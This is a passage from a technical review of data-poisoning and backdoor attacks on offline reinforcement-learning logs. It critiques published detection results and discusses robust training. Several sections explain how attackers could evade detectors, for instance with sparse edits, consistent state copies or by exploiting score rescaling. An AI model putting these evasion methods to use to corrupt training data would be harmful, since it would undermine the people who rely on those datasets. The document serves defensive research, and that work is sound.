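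In the main SWAAP experiments, the attacker also knows the weights of the defender's reference model. An auditor with a separately trained model would compute somewhat different residuals, which the attacker couldn't match as precisely.

An auditor can estimate the error to expect by using an ensemble, which is a set of separately trained models. Their predictions usually agree in well-documented situations and differ in rare ones, so the auditor divides each residual by the spread of the predictions. A residual of 0.30 where the predictions differ by 0.20 gives a score of 1.5, while a residual of 0.05 where they differ by 0.01 gives a score of 5. This lowers the scores of honest records of rare behaviour, but also those of any false records that an attacker places among them. Zhou and colleagues concentrate their changes in rare behaviour. Qiu and colleagues call for dynamics models that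 account for uncertainty, but the benefit against poisoning depends on whether the attacker avoids rare situations.

### Errors and uncertainty in the value function

The TD error depends on the reward as well as the next state, so changing the robot's reward from 2.1 to 12.1 raised the error from 0.1 to 10.1. But if the value function is trained on the suspect log, and its network is flexible enough to fit that one forged record, training raises the predicted value from 200 to about 210 and the TD error disappears.

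Unaltered records can also have large TD errors. *CS-GBA* alters the records with the largest errors, so an auditor who already expects large errors in those records has less reason to suspect them. An attacker can even make a record look more ordinary by altering it. Suppose an unaltered step turned out unusually well, with a reward of 2.1 and a TD error of 1.5. Lowering the reward to 0.6 brings the error to zero and removes the evidence that the action was good.

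*Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses uncertainty about the value instead. Its method, TRACER, trains several networks to estimate a distribution of possible values for each state, action and reward. Other networks predict the state, action and reward from this distribution and the remaining fields, so an inconsistency in any field can affect the distribution. TRACER then estimates the distribution's entropy H, a measure of its spread, from the gaps between its quantiles.

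TRACER doesn't flag records. It multiplies each record's contribution to part of the training loss by

weight = 1 / exp(H)

For a value spread evenly over a range of width w, exp(H) equals w. Ignoring a rescaling step, a record whose value could lie anywhere in a range of 40 therefore gets a quarter of the weight of one with a range of 10. The weighting needs no threshold, and a wrongly suspected record still has some influence.

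The method relies on corrupted records having more uncertain values. That is plausible for the corruption Yang and colleagues tested, in which they altered 30% of the records with random noise or with changes computed from a value function. It is less plausible for a backdoor, because if every record with the trigger has a similar action and the same high reward, the networks' value estimates for those records can have little uncertainty. The method also gives less weight to uncorrupted records with unpredictable outcomes, such as those of a robot about to fall, because their values have high entropy too.

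To check that entropy separates corrupted records from clean ones, Yang and colleagues repeatedly drew 32 of each and counted how often the corrupted group had the higher average. Averaging over groups makes the separation look sharper than it is for single records. If the average entropies differ by half a standard deviation, the corrupted group of 32 has the higher average about 98% of the time, but a single corrupted record has higher entropy than a single clean one only about 64% of the time.

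### Patterns inside a trained network

A model that has learned a backdoor must process triggered states differently from other states. Two detectors from image classification look for this difference inside the network. Both first train a model on the suspect data, then save the activations h of one of its later layers for every record.

Activation clustering divides the records of each class into two groups with similar activity. If one group is small and compact, it may consist of poisoned records. Spectral signatures finds the direction v in which the activity varies most, and scores each record by how far it lies along that direction:

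score = (v · (h − average h))²

This works only if the poison dominates the variation. If a fraction ε of the records is poisoned and their activity is shifted by Δ, they add ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance in the direction of the shift. For this added variance to match that of the honest data, Δ has to be about 3.3 standard deviations if 10% of the records are poisoned, and about 10 if 1% are.

Spectral signatures and clustering are also harder to apply to robot logs than to labeled images. An auditor can compare images that share a label, such as cats, but a robot's actions are continuous and have no natural classes, so the auditor has to choose a grouping or compare all records at once. The greatest variation in a walking robot's log is probably between the phases of its stride. Spectral signatures might then give the highest scores to the most extreme leg positions, and clustering might separate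 left steps from right ones.

Both detectors also depend on a shared pattern among the poisoned records. Gong and colleagues tested both on their own attack, which produces such a pattern. Zhou and colleagues' disguised sequences have no common trigger, so there is no particular reason to expect a network to group them together.

### Separating noise from data with a diffusion model

The detectors so far work best with clean training data, which an auditor may not have. *ADG* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a diffusion model directly on the suspect log. Training adds known amounts of noise to the data, and the model learns to remove it. A good model should predict more noise for a record that already contains noise than for a clean one.

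Such a model eventually fails if it is trained in the usual way on a corrupted log. Liu, Yang and colleagues found that the detector had some success early in training but then overfitted the corrupted records, learning to reproduce the corruption as if it were part of the data.

ADG avoids this by adding enough noise to every record that clean and corrupted records become hard to tell apart. It trains the model to remove noise only above that starting level, because at lower levels the model could learn the details of the corruption. If the starting level is too low, the model can still learn the corruption, and if it is too high, the noise hides the real data as well.

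ADG scores a record by taking a window of consecutive steps centred on it and computing the squared size of the noise that the model predicts for the middle step. It rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 and flags records above a threshold as corrupted. A second diffusion model, trained on the remaining records, then repairs the flagged ones. ADG helped the learners more as the window widened from a single step to include neighbouring steps, but the benefit then levelled off.

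Liu, Yang and colleagues derive the strength of the signal in relation to the score of a clean record:

signal-to-noise ratio = ι²ᾱ / ((1 − ᾱ)σ²)

Here ι is the size of the corruption, ᾱ is the fraction of the original signal's variance that remains at the chosen noise level, and σ² is the variance of the model's prediction error. Because ι is squared, a change one-twentieth as large gives a signal 400 times weaker. The tests altered 30% of the records, and random changes to a reading could be as large as that reading's standard deviation over the whole log. Many of the poisoning attacks described earlier make smaller changes.

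The derivation also assumes that the corruption is random noise. An attacker can instead write a false but smooth sequence with no noise to predict, such as the output of the second simulator that Franzmeyer and colleagues used. An attacker may also be able to exploit the rescaling. If it divides by the largest score in the log, planting one extremely noisy record could push all the other scores below the threshold, unless the auditor removes that record first.

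A cleaner model of the data still doesn't separate altered records from genuine but rare ones. Suppose a log of a million records contains 5,000 from genuine stumbles and 5,000 altered ones, and both kinds get similarly high scores. If the auditor deletes the 5,000 records with the highest scores, about 2,500 of them will be stumbles, and the log will lose half of its examples of how to recover. Zhou and colleagues caused a similar loss by deleting rare sequences.

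### Evidence that builds up along a trajectory

CUSUM, a method from industrial quality control, pools weak evidence from successive steps by keeping a running total of the residuals:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

where xₜ is the latest residual and k is slightly above its usual value. The auditor flags the trajectory when C exceeds a threshold. Suppose honest residuals are all 1.0, altered ones are 2.0 and k is 1.2. Twenty altered steps in a row bring the total to 16. If only every tenth step is altered, the total rises to 0.8 and returns to zero four steps later, so it never accumulates. The SWAAP paper tests a detector of this type, while the attack itself chooses individual transitions wherever they are most useful to it.

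*Learning Retrospective Knowledge with Reverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies a similar idea to rewards. It learns how much reward an agent should already have collected by the time it reaches a given state, whereas an ordinary value function predicts future rewards. Older rewards count for less. If the walking robot earns 2 per step and the discount factor is 0.9, the total should settle at about 20. Adding 0.1 to every reward raises the total to about 21, but adding 0.1 to a single reward raises it by at most 0.1, and the effect fades over later steps.

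The method detected both false rewards and changes in the agent's behaviour. In those tests, the anomalies occurred at every step of the second half of a run, and the detector had learned from a period without anomalies. A sparse attack on a log with no clean portion would be much harder to detect.

The recurrent autoencoder in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* reconstructs each observation using the preceding ones as context, so it can catch an observation that is normal on its own but doesn't follow from the last few steps. Zhou and colleagues suggested filtering implausible sequences to defend against their attack, but did not test that defence.

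### Two copies of every state

Logs in the (s, a, r, s′) format contain a simpler kind of evidence. The walking robot's first record ends in the state (1.19, 2.10), so the next record has to begin with (1.19, 2.10). In an unbroken trajectory, every state except the first and last appears twice, and the two copies should agree to the last digit. If an attacker edits one of them, a direct comparison exposes the edit however small it is. The auditor needs no model, no reference data and no threshold, and an honest log raises no false alarms. (The comparison doesn't show which copy is false, and it can't check actions or rewards.)

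Published attacks and tests differ in whether they keep the copies consistent:

| Attack or test | What it edits | Do the copies still agree? |
|---|---|---|
| *CS-GBA* | State, action and reward of each chosen record | No, because the previous record keeps the true state |
| Gong and colleagues | State, action and reward, in a log that stores each state once | Yes, if the learner takes the next state from the following record |
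| Zhou and colleagues | States and actions in short sequences | Unclear, since they define the changes only for state–action pairs |
| SWAAP, standard version | Next state only | No |
| SWAAP, trajectory-consistent version | Both copies | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues | State and next state as separate fields | Apparently not, when only one of them changes |
| Liu, Yang and colleagues | States in a log that stores each state once | Yes |

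If an attacker followed the pseudocode in *CS-GBA* on a million-step log, the comparison would find nearly 50,000 mismatches, although the paper presents its trigger as hard to detect. The comparison would miss only the altered records at the start of a trajectory and any whose true value already equaled the trigger. A careful attacker could avoid the mismatches by also editing the previous record.

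Many developers shuffle their data before training, but an auditor can still run the check. Continuous readings almost never repeat exactly, so the auditor can search the whole log for a record that begins with each next state. In HalfCheetah's medium data, only the final state of each trajectory has no successor, so a clean shuffled copy should have about 1,000 unmatched next states. The attack in *CS-GBA* would add tens of thousands. If an attacker edited only 100 records, the count would rise to about 1,100, which an auditor might overlook without a list of where the trajectories end.

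Keeping only a random sample of the transitions weakens the check far more. In a 10% sample, nine out of ten next states no longer have a matching record, even if nobody has altered them. The search also fails in environments with few distinct states, such as small mazes, because a false state will usually match some other record. If a log stores each state only once, the check has no second copy to compare, but an attacker also can't make two copies disagree.

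An attacker who edits both copies of a state has to make the false value fit both the step that ends there and the step that starts there. If the attacker adds 0.3 to the robot's speed in both copies, the log contains an unexplained jump followed by an unexplained drop. An auditor looking for this pattern can combine the two residuals, which raises the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of about 1.4 if their errors are independent.

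The trajectory-consistent version of SWAAP reduces this mismatch by choosing false states from which the model can still predict the next logged state. On a simulated walking humanoid, it lowered the return from 868 to 784 by altering 5% of the states. The standard version lowered it to 775 by altering 10% of the transitions. The SWAAP paper describes the consistent version as weaker, but these two results differ by less than the variation between runs. So, at least on this task, evading the comparison seems to have weakened the attack only slightly.

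## How did detectors perform on poisoned reinforcement learning datasets?

Gong and colleagues planted backdoor records that all carry the same trigger, so activation clustering and spectral signatures should have had a good chance of finding them. The group tested both detectors and published enough numbers to compare the results with guessing.

### Two backdoor detectors on four poisoned logs

Gong and colleagues tested the detectors on the nine agents trained on each of their four logs, three from simulated robots and one from a driving simulator, with 10% of the records poisoned. They fed each agent a mixture of triggered and normal observations, recorded the activity in its second-to-last layer and compressed that activity to three numbers per observation. Activation clustering split the observations into two groups and labelled a group as triggered if it held less than 35% of them.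 Spectral signatures flags a preset number of observations, which in this test was 1.2 times the true number of poisoned ones. A real auditor wouldn't know the true number.

Each cell in the table gives precision and then recall, averaged over five repeats.

| Robot | Clustering, average of nine agents | Clustering, most precise agent | Spectral signatures, average of nine agents | Spectral signatures, most precise agent |
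|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 10.4%, 17.3% | 18.8%, 28.6% | 9.3%, 10.6% | 31.1%, 35.0% |
| HalfCheetah | 5.1%, 12.5% | 10.8%, 3.5% | 6.9%, 7.1% | 26.0%, 30.2% |
| Walker2d | 18.7%, 35.9% | 98.7%, 70.0% | 19.0%, 30.5% | 63.4%, 73.9% |

(The nine clustering precisions for Hopper actually average 12.0%, not the published 10.4%.)

Random flagging has a precision of about the share of poisoned observations in the mixture, however many are flagged. Gong and colleagues don't state that share, but it was probably 10%, like the poisoning rate. If so, a clustering split unrelated to the trigger would also have a precision of about 10%. Four of the clustering precisions are exactly 10.0%, with recalls of 24.0%, 24.9%, 49.8% and 78.9%.

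Two of those four recalls exceed 35%, which is inconsistent with the other figures. Recall equals the flagged group's precision times its share of the observations, divided by the poisoned share. With precision and the poisoned share both at 10%, a group smaller than 35% of the observations can't have a recall above 35%. Either the scoring didn't follow the 35% rule or less than 10% of the mixture was poisoned. If the poisoned share was 4%, a precision of 10% would be 2.5 times the precision of random guessing.

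If 10% of the observations are poisoned, the averages for Hopper and HalfCheetah are close to chance or below it. F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, support the same conclusion. Flagging every observation would give an F1 of 0.18, whereas clustering averaged 0.14 on Hopper and 0.06 on HalfCheetah, and spectral signatures averaged 0.10 and 0.08. On Walker2d, both methods did slightly better than flagging everything, with averages of 0.21 for clustering and 0.22 for spectral signatures.

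Average recall was well below half on all three robots, which supports Gong and colleagues' conclusion that most poisoned observations escape detection. They infer this from the low precision, but precision only measures the share of flagged observations that are poisoned. For example, clustering through the behaviour-cloning agent on Walker2d had a precision of 10.0% but flagged 78.9% of the poison.

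### What the averages hide

A detector can have zero precision because it flagged only clean observations or because it flagged nothing. Clustering flags nothing when neither group is small enough. On HalfCheetah, its precision was zero for four of the nine agents and averaged 9.3% for the other five. The overall average of 5.1% therefore doesn't show that clustering did worse than chance whenever it flagged something.

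Spectral signatures always flags some observations, so a precision of zero is more informative for this method. It had a precision of zero for seven of the eighteen agents on Hopper and HalfCheetah. In a mixture of 1,000 observations with 100 poisoned, it would flag 120. A random choice of 120 would include about 12 poisoned observations, and the chance of it including none is less than one in 100,000. For those seven agents, the poisoned observations probably lay close to the average along the direction that the method examines, where its scores are lowest. A trigger made of median velocities might well have this effect. Flagging the observations with the lowest scores would have done better than chance for these agents, but an auditor would have needed labels to know that.

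Two of the Walker2d results for spectral signatures look wrong. The method flags 1.2 times as many observations as are poisoned, so its recall must be 1.2 times its precision. Most of the published results roughly fit this ratio, but CQL has a precision of 24.5% and a published recall of 62.0%, when the recall should be about 29%. Another agent has a precision of 9.6% and a published recall of 50.2%, when the recall should be about 12%. The average recall of 30.5% is therefore probably too high.

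Detection performance varied most between agents trained on the same dataset. On Walker2d, clustering had 98.7% precision and 70.0% recall with CQL, 36.0% precision and 100% recall with IQL, and zero on both measures with two other agents. Without CQL, its average precision on Walker2d would be 8.7%. On the driving dataset, clustering detected all the poisoned transitions with CQL and IQL, with no false positives for CQL and 89.3% precision for IQL. It detected none with three other agents.

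The strength of the backdoor doesn't explain these differences. On the driving task, 20 consecutive steps with the trigger lowered IQL's performance by only 9.1%, yet clustering that agent's activations found every poisoned observation. The three agents for which clustering found none lost 49% to 54% of their performance. An agent can evidently respond strongly to a trigger even when its second-to-last layer doesn't clearly separate triggered observations from normal ones.

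Choosing an agent by how well it performs without the trigger would have worked for an auditor on the driving log, but it would have been unreliable on Walker2d. On the driving log, clustering found all the poison using each of the three best-performing agents. On Walker2d, the best-performing agent was CQL, but clustering using the second-best agent had a precision of 0.1%.

Agreement between agents might be a better guide. On the driving log, CQL, IQL and a third agent would all have flagged nearly the same observations, which would be very unlikely if their splits were random and unrelated. But agents could also agree on a natural division, such as between straight roads and bends, so agreement alone wouldn't show that someone had tampered with the log.

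Gong and colleagues also tried Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct a trigger from a trained model. It identified a trigger in two of 36 poisoned agents. They attribute the low count to the backdoor having no fixed target, since the trigger makes the agent behave badly in general instead of producing one particular output. They report no results for clean agents, so there is no false positive rate to compare the count with. If Neural Cleanse wrongly reported a trigger in 5% of clean agents, that would be about two in 36.

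The same gap affects the 35% rule in activation clustering. The rule can be used to test a whole dataset, since a log with no small group passes. But a walking robot's unpoisoned observations might also fall into a large group and a small one, and testing only on poisoned logs can't show how often that happens.

None of the three methods used the forged actions or rewards in the log. The test also did not include a count of repeated velocity readings, which would probably have exposed the trigger on the three robots. The results therefore show that two backdoor detectors borrowed from image classification were unreliable on these logs, but not that the poison was hard to detect.

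### An image detector on disguised sequences

Zhou and colleagues designed an attack that disguises rare sequences as common ones. They altered 5% of the records, ran GradCon, a detector designed for images, and report results for three simulated robots. GradCon's average F1 was 12.5% in a column headed "poison" and 12.0% in one headed "clean". They conclude that the changes were almost undetectable, but they don't define the two columns.

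If 5% of the tested data was poisoned, as stated, the two columns can't be separate scores for identifying clean records and identifying poisoned ones. The "clean" column has an average recall of 24.7% and an average precision of 7.6%. In a log of a million records with 950,000 clean ones, this recall would mean that GradCon correctly classified about 235,000 records as clean. At a precision of 7.6%, it would have had to classify about 3.1 million records as clean, three times as many as the log contains.

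More plausibly, both columns describe the same records before and after the attack altered them. In that case, GradCon flagged 24.7% of them before the attack and 24.8% afterwards. This would be decent evidence of stealth, because the alterations barely changed the share of records flagged.

On that reading, though, GradCon did better than chance. Its precision on the poisoned data was 7.8%, compared with 5% for random flagging. Its recall was 24.8%, which implies that it flagged about 16% of the log. Flagging that much at random would have found only about 16% of the altered records. The chosen records were apparently a little unusual from the start, which makes sense for an attack that selects rare behaviour. But turning rare behaviour into common behaviour should have made them less suspicious, and the figures show no sign of that.

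Neither reading is certain, and the F1 scores add to the doubt because only one of the six individual scores matches the value calculated from its reported precision and recall. For Hopper's poisoned data, a precision of 7.6% and a recall of 24.5% give an F1 of 11.6%, not the published 12.8%. Averaging over several runs could produce such differences, but Zhou and colleagues don't mention repeating this test.

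They also compare the 12.5% with an F1 of over 87% that GradCon achieved on other datasets. F1 depends heavily on how common the anomalies are. A detector that flags 90% of anomalies and 10% of normal records has an F1 of 90% if half of the records are anomalies, but only 47% if 5% are, even though it is just as good at telling the two apart. A difference in how common anomalies are could explain part of the drop from 87% to 12.5%.

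GradCon was also a doubtful choice. It scored individual data points, whereas this attack rewrites short sequences of behaviour. A detector that compares each state with the next, or checks a logged next state against the physics, would use evidence that GradCon apparently lacked. Zhou and colleagues base their claim that the attack evades "existing detection methods" on GradCon alone, and they don't specify whether they trained it on clean data or on the poisoned log, or how they chose its threshold.

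### Entropy and noise scores under heavy corruption

Two methods designed to make offline learning robust, TRACER and ADG, also separate corrupted records from clean ones. Their tests changed the data more often and by larger amounts than most of the attacks described so far.

TRACER gives less weight to records whose estimated values have high entropy. Yang and colleagues corrupted all four fields in 30% of the data, then compared the average entropy of 32 corrupted and 32 clean records in each of 500 batches. They repeated this every 50 epochs over 3,000 epochs of training. The number of batches in which the corrupted group had the higher average would be about 250 by chance. In the published curves from three training runs, this count fluctuates but generally rises during training.

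The corrupted records also tended to have higher entropy when TRACER didn't use entropy to weight the loss. This control helps rule out the weighting as the cause of the gap. A record that gets little weight remains poorly fitted, which could keep its entropy high and its weight low.

The table converts these group comparisons into comparisons of single records, assuming that entropies are normally distributed with the same spread in both classes. The counts are examples and were not read from the curves.

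| Batches out of 500 in which the corrupted group has the higher entropy | Chance that one corrupted record has higher entropy than one clean record |
|---|---|
| 250 | 50% |
| 400 | 56% |
| 475 | 61% |
| 495 | 66% |

Even in the last row, a threshold that flags 5% of clean records would catch only 14% of corrupted ones. About 55% of the flagged records would be corrupted if 30% of the log were corrupted, but under 3% would be if only 1% of the log were. These errors matter less for TRACER, which only adjusts weights, than for an auditor who wants to delete records. An auditor also couldn't form the groups, because that requires knowing which records are corrupted.

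The corruption in this test wasn't adaptive. In the adversarial version, Yang and colleagues used pretrained value functions to choose the changes to states, actions and next states, and reversed the sign of the rewards. They didn't design any of these changes to keep entropy low. An attacker who knew about TRACER could add low entropy as a second goal, and the test doesn't show how much damage the attack would still do.

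ADG scores each record by how much noise a diffusion model predicts in it. In the random-noise tests, Liu, Yang and colleagues added uniform noise to each reading, scaled to that reading's standard deviation over the whole log. At a scale of 1, the noise has a standard deviation 0.58 times that of the reading. If a robot's reading normally changes by a tenth of its standard deviation from one step to the next, this noise is almost six times as large as a normal step. Because ADG uses neighbouring steps, it should detect such records much more easily than records with small, consistent changes.

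For the adversarial version, Liu, Yang and colleagues optimised the noise to lower the output of pretrained value functions. As with TRACER, the attack targeted the learner, not the detector.

Liu, Yang and colleagues also compared ADG with perfect detection. They trained five algorithms on four versions of three robots' logs: the clean log, the corrupted log, the corrupted log with exactly the altered records removed, and the corrupted log after ADG had repaired it. Removing the altered records didn't fully restore performance, especially when the algorithms had only a tenth of the data. They attribute this to the loss of important sequences. ADG's repaired log worked about as well as perfect removal for algorithms that learn from single transitions, and much better for those that learn from whole sequences.

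This is good evidence that ADG helps learners, but it doesn't measure how accurately ADG detects corruption. If ADG wrongly flags a clean record and its repair model leaves the record almost unchanged, the learner's return would be the same as if ADG had never flagged it. But an auditor who deleted flagged records instead of repairing them would lose every clean record that ADG wrongly flagged.

### Claims of stealth without a detection test

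Qiu and colleagues claim in their abstract that their attack evades state-of-the-art statistical and spectral defences. Their experiments measure only the trained agents' returns. They don't report a false positive rate, recall or a comparison of the poisoned log with a clean one, so they give no direct evidence for the claim. They cite COPA for anomaly detectors and outlier removal, but COPA certifies learners and doesn't look for unusual records.

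There is reason to expect the opposite, because the attack changes each record in proportion to its TD error. Suppose the squared changes over a million records sum to 2,500, an average of 0.0025 per record. A record with a typical TD error then changes by about 0.05, but one with a TD error 20 times as large changes by 1.0.

The attack also pushes each record in the direction that raises its TD error fastest, so a value function trained on clean reference data would tend to give the altered records even larger errors than before. They might then stand out in a ranking by TD error, but a value function trained on the poisoned log could learn to fit them. The returns are not evidence for one outcome over the other.

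*CS-GBA* claims to bypass anomaly filters but measures stealth by the agent's return when the trigger is absent. That is a sensible measure of whether a developer testing the agent would notice a problem, but it doesn't measure whether an auditor would notice one in the log, where tens of thousands of records might have the same value in one column and next states that don't match.

Some of the differences that *CS-GBA* presents as evidence are also tiny. On HalfCheetah, the CQL agent's return without the trigger was 4726, compared with 4695 for the backdoor of Gong and colleagues. *CS-GBA* calls this superior stealth, but the difference is under 1%, and the paper gives no measure of spread for it.

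Larger drops in return do work as a warning about the dataset as a whole. When *CS-GBA* altered 10% of Hopper's log instead of 5%, the CQL agent's return without the trigger fell from 1941 to 937. On Walker2d it fell from 3430 to 2382. A developer who knew that such logs usually give returns of about 2,000 on Hopper and 3,400 on Walker2d would investigate, but one who had only the poisoned log might conclude that the data were mediocre.

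*CS-GBA* also treats CQL as a form of anomaly detection that the attack must get past. But CQL doesn't flag or remove any records, and it handles an altered action like any other logged action. An attack that succeeds against CQL can therefore influence the learner, but an anomaly detector might still find it.

### Attackers who know the detector

An attack designed without a particular detector in mind may get past it but be caught by the next one, and even a detector that catches the attack may miss a revised version. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) is a well-known example from supervised learning. It studied detectors that remove suspicious training examples before a classifier learns from them, using distances to neighbouring examples, the loss on each example and other common scores. These detectors stopped earlier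 attacks that weren't designed to evade them.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang designed three attacks to evade detectors. The attacks looked for the most harmful examples that would still pass, and placed poisoned examples close together so that each looked less isolated. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

These numbers don't apply to robot logs, where a false state may also have to be consistent with the records before and after it. The same method can still be used there. For example, an attacker who expects activation clustering could vary the trigger, and one who expects a check of dynamics residuals could keep each change within the dynamics model's usual error, as the SWAAP attack on world models does.

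The illusory attacks of Franzmeyer and colleagues show how much this matters, since they escaped a detector that usually caught an attack limited only in size. But both kinds of attack acted on trained agents in operation and could alter every step. If each altered step shifts the residual by 0.2 standard deviations, altering all 1,000 steps of an episode moves the average residual by about six standard errors. Altering only ten moves it by 0.06 standard errors, which is too little for any detector based on the average to pick up. A high detection rate for such attacks is therefore weak evidence that a detector would find poisoning in 1% of a log.

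### What a fair test would report

A fair test would include the percentage of the data that was poisoned and the detector's recall at a few fixed false positive rates, such as 1% and 0.1%. Readers could then calculate precision for other poisoning rates. For example, a detector with 40% recall at a 0.1% false positive rate has 98% precision when 10% of the log is poisoned, 80% when 1% is, and 29% when 0.1% is. For activation clustering on Walker2d, the published figures imply a false positive rate of about 0.1% with CQL and 20% with IQL, assuming 10% of the data was poisoned. If recall stayed the same at a 1% poisoning rate, precision would fall from 36% to 5% with IQL, but only to about 87% with CQL.

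Researchers should measure the false positive rate on clean logs as well as on the clean part of poisoned ones. Testing a dataset-level detector takes many clean logs, because each log gives only one result. If the detector is tested on 60 clean logs and raises no alarms, its false positive rate is probably below 5%. Benchmarks have far fewer than 60 logs per task, but researchers with a simulator can record more.

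An overall false positive rate can hide the loss of rare but useful behaviour. In a log of a million records, wrongly flagging half of 5,000 genuine stumbles adds only 0.25 percentage points to that rate. Testers could reveal such losses by reporting false positives separately for rare behaviour.

For a realistic setup, testers should also choose thresholds without using the labels and describe any clean data the detector learned from. They should include simple checks, such as range filters, counts of repeated values and comparisons of the two copies of each state. If one of these finds the poison, a more elaborate detector's failure is weak evidence that the attack is well hidden. Reporting results separately for each learner and training run would keep one CQL agent from doubling an average.

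Attack sizes should be measured on a scale that relates to detection, such as the standard deviation of a dynamics model's prediction errors on clean data. A tester could repeat the attack with changes of 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3 standard deviations, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%, to see where detection begins to fail and whether the attack still does damage there.

The evaluation should then include an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the detector and may use a copy of it. The useful result is how much damage the attack still does after evading the detector. If an attacker lowers an agent's return by 80% when ignoring the detector but by only 20% when evading it, the detector has protected the learner even though its recall on the adaptive attack is close to zero.

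Finally, testers should delete the flagged records, retrain the agent and measure its return with and without any trigger. They would need to compare the results with those from deleting the same number of records at random, to see how much losing data lowers the return, and from deleting exactly the poisoned records, to see how much better detection could help.

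## What protects a learner when the corrupted transitions cannot be found?

Some training methods limit the damage from altered records that a detector misses. TRACER and ADG give suspicious records less weight or repair them, so they help only when an altered record looks suspicious. Robust regression works if altered records are few enough in every region of the data, and certified training does not depend on what they look like.

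### Regression that resists outliers

Suppose the walking robot's log has 100 records of one state–action pair, and their rewards vary around 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If an attacker changes one reward to minus one million, the average falls to about −10,000, but the median stays close to 2.0. An attacker who replaces ten rewards can shift the median by about 0.07, however extreme the false values are. If the log is ten times as long and the attacker again replaces 10% of the rewards, the shift is still about 0.07.

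Zhang and colleagues use regression with this kind of resistance in an algorithm called robust least-squares value iteration, or R-LSVI. It learns a task of H steps by working backwards from the end:

1. Split the log at random into H parts, one for each step, and set the value of every state after the last step to zero.
2. Starting with the last step, compute a target for each record in that step's part: the reward plus the value already estimated for the next state.
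3. Use robust regression to predict these targets from d known features of the state and action.
4. Subtract a penalty Γ(s, a) from the prediction to get Q(s, a), and keep the result between zero and the number of steps left.
5. In each state, choose the action with the highest Q, use that Q as the state's value, and move to the previous step.

The random split simplifies the proof, and a practical version could leave it out. If the log covers every direction in the feature space by at least ξ, the penalty can be zero. The loss compared with the best policy is then at most

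c × [ (σ + H) √(H³ × poly(d)) / (ξ√N) + (σ + H) H² ε / ξ ]

where σ measures the noise in the rewards, poly(d) is a polynomial in the number of features, and c depends on the confidence required. The left-hand term halves when the log becomes four times as long. The right-hand term is the loss of order ε/ξ described earlier, which more data doesn't reduce.

That leftover term can be very large. Rewards average between 0 and 1 per step, so no policy can lose more than H. If c is 1 and σ is small, the term is below H only when the poisoning rate ε is below ξ/H². With ξ = 0.1, ε must be below 0.1% for a task of 10 steps and below 0.001% for a task of 100 steps. These limits may be too pessimistic, because the corresponding lower bound grows with H, while the leftover term grows with H³.

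When coverage is poor, the penalty protects the learner from actions whose few records an attacker could have replaced. For a table of states and actions, the part of the penalty that depends on the poisoning rate ε is roughly H√(ε/p), where p is the state-action pair's share of the log. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, this part is about a tenth of H for a pair with 1% of the log and about a third of H for a pair with 0.1%. It doesn't shrink as the log grows, and it applies even when the log is clean. The owner also has to supply an upper limit on ε. With this penalty, the learner does nearly as well as the best policy that the log covers well, and its loss from corruption grows with √ε. Cutting the poisoning rate by a factor of 100 therefore cuts this loss only by a factor of ten.

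The proofs assume that rewards and next states depend linearly on known features. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no neural network version that works well in practice.

### Limiting the pull of large errors

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, start from a neural-network learner instead. They found that IQL withstood corrupted data better than several other offline algorithms, and credit this to the way it learns its policy, by imitating logged actions. Their theory limits the loss from corruption to

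2R_max √(Mζ/N) / (1 − γ)²

where ζ is the total corruption and M, which is at least 1, measures how well the data cover the policies involved. They call it a mild assumption that ζ grows more slowly than N, which would make the loss vanish in a large log. But an attacker who alters a fixed 1% of the records makes ζ grow in proportion to N, so the bound stops shrinking. It is also loose. With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, and the best possible M, changing about a dozen rewards in a million by the full range is enough to make the bound exceed the largest possible loss.

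Their improved learner, Robust IQL, makes three changes. It rescales every reading by its mean and standard deviation, replaces the squared TD error with the Huber loss, and combines the predictions of several Q-networks. In tests that corrupted all four fields, removing the Huber loss hurt performance most. For a TD error x and a cutoff k, the loss is

x² / (2k) if |x| ≤ k

|x| − k/2 if |x| > k

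The slope of the loss determines how strongly a record influences the prediction. Under a squared loss, the influence is proportional to the error, so a TD error of 10.1 has 101 times the influence of an error of 0.1. Under the Huber loss, the influence stops growing once the error reaches a cutoff, k. With k = 0.5, the larger error has only five times the influence of the smaller one.

The benefit depends on how the attacker spreads the changes. Suppose one state–action pair's rewards have normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the cutoff is also 0.5. Each attack in this table adds the same total amount to the rewards:

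| Attack on the pair's rewards | Shift under squared loss | Shift under Huber loss |
|---|---|---|
| Raise 1% of them by 10 | 0.1 | 0.007 |
| Raise 10% of them by 1 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Raise all of them by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The Huber loss removes most of the damage from a few huge errors but none from a small, uniform shift. That shift, shown in the last row, is also the attack in which no record stands out. Yang, Zhong and colleagues prove that with the Huber loss, the estimated values converge to the true ones even when the errors are sometimes extreme, provided that the errors average zero. An attacker who consistently pushes rewards in one direction violates that condition, so the guarantee does not cover a uniform shift.

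Huge errors do occur when an attacker changes next states, because the value of a false next state may be far from that of the true one. In the group's measurements, corrupting next states made extreme training targets much more common, whereas corrupting rewards hardly did.

The ensemble of Q-networks lowers the value estimates of uncertain records. IQL usually trains two networks and uses the lower prediction, but false next states can make this repeatedly lower the estimates until they collapse. Robust IQL trains more networks and uses a low quantile of their predictions. For example, if five networks predict 190, 195, 200, 205 and 210 for a clean record and the learner uses the second-lowest, the estimate is 5 points below the average. If they predict 120, 160, 200, 240 and 280 for a corrupted record, the estimate is 40 points below the average, and the policy imitates the record's action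 less. In the group's tests, estimates were reduced more for corrupted records than for clean ones. As with TRACER, though, the networks may agree on a consistent false pattern such as a backdoor.

The main tests altered one field at a time in 30% of the records of three simulated robots, using the same kinds of random and adversarial corruption as the TRACER tests. The table gives averages over twelve settings, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The losses are relative to training on clean data.

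| Learner | Random corruption | Average loss | Adversarial corruption | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
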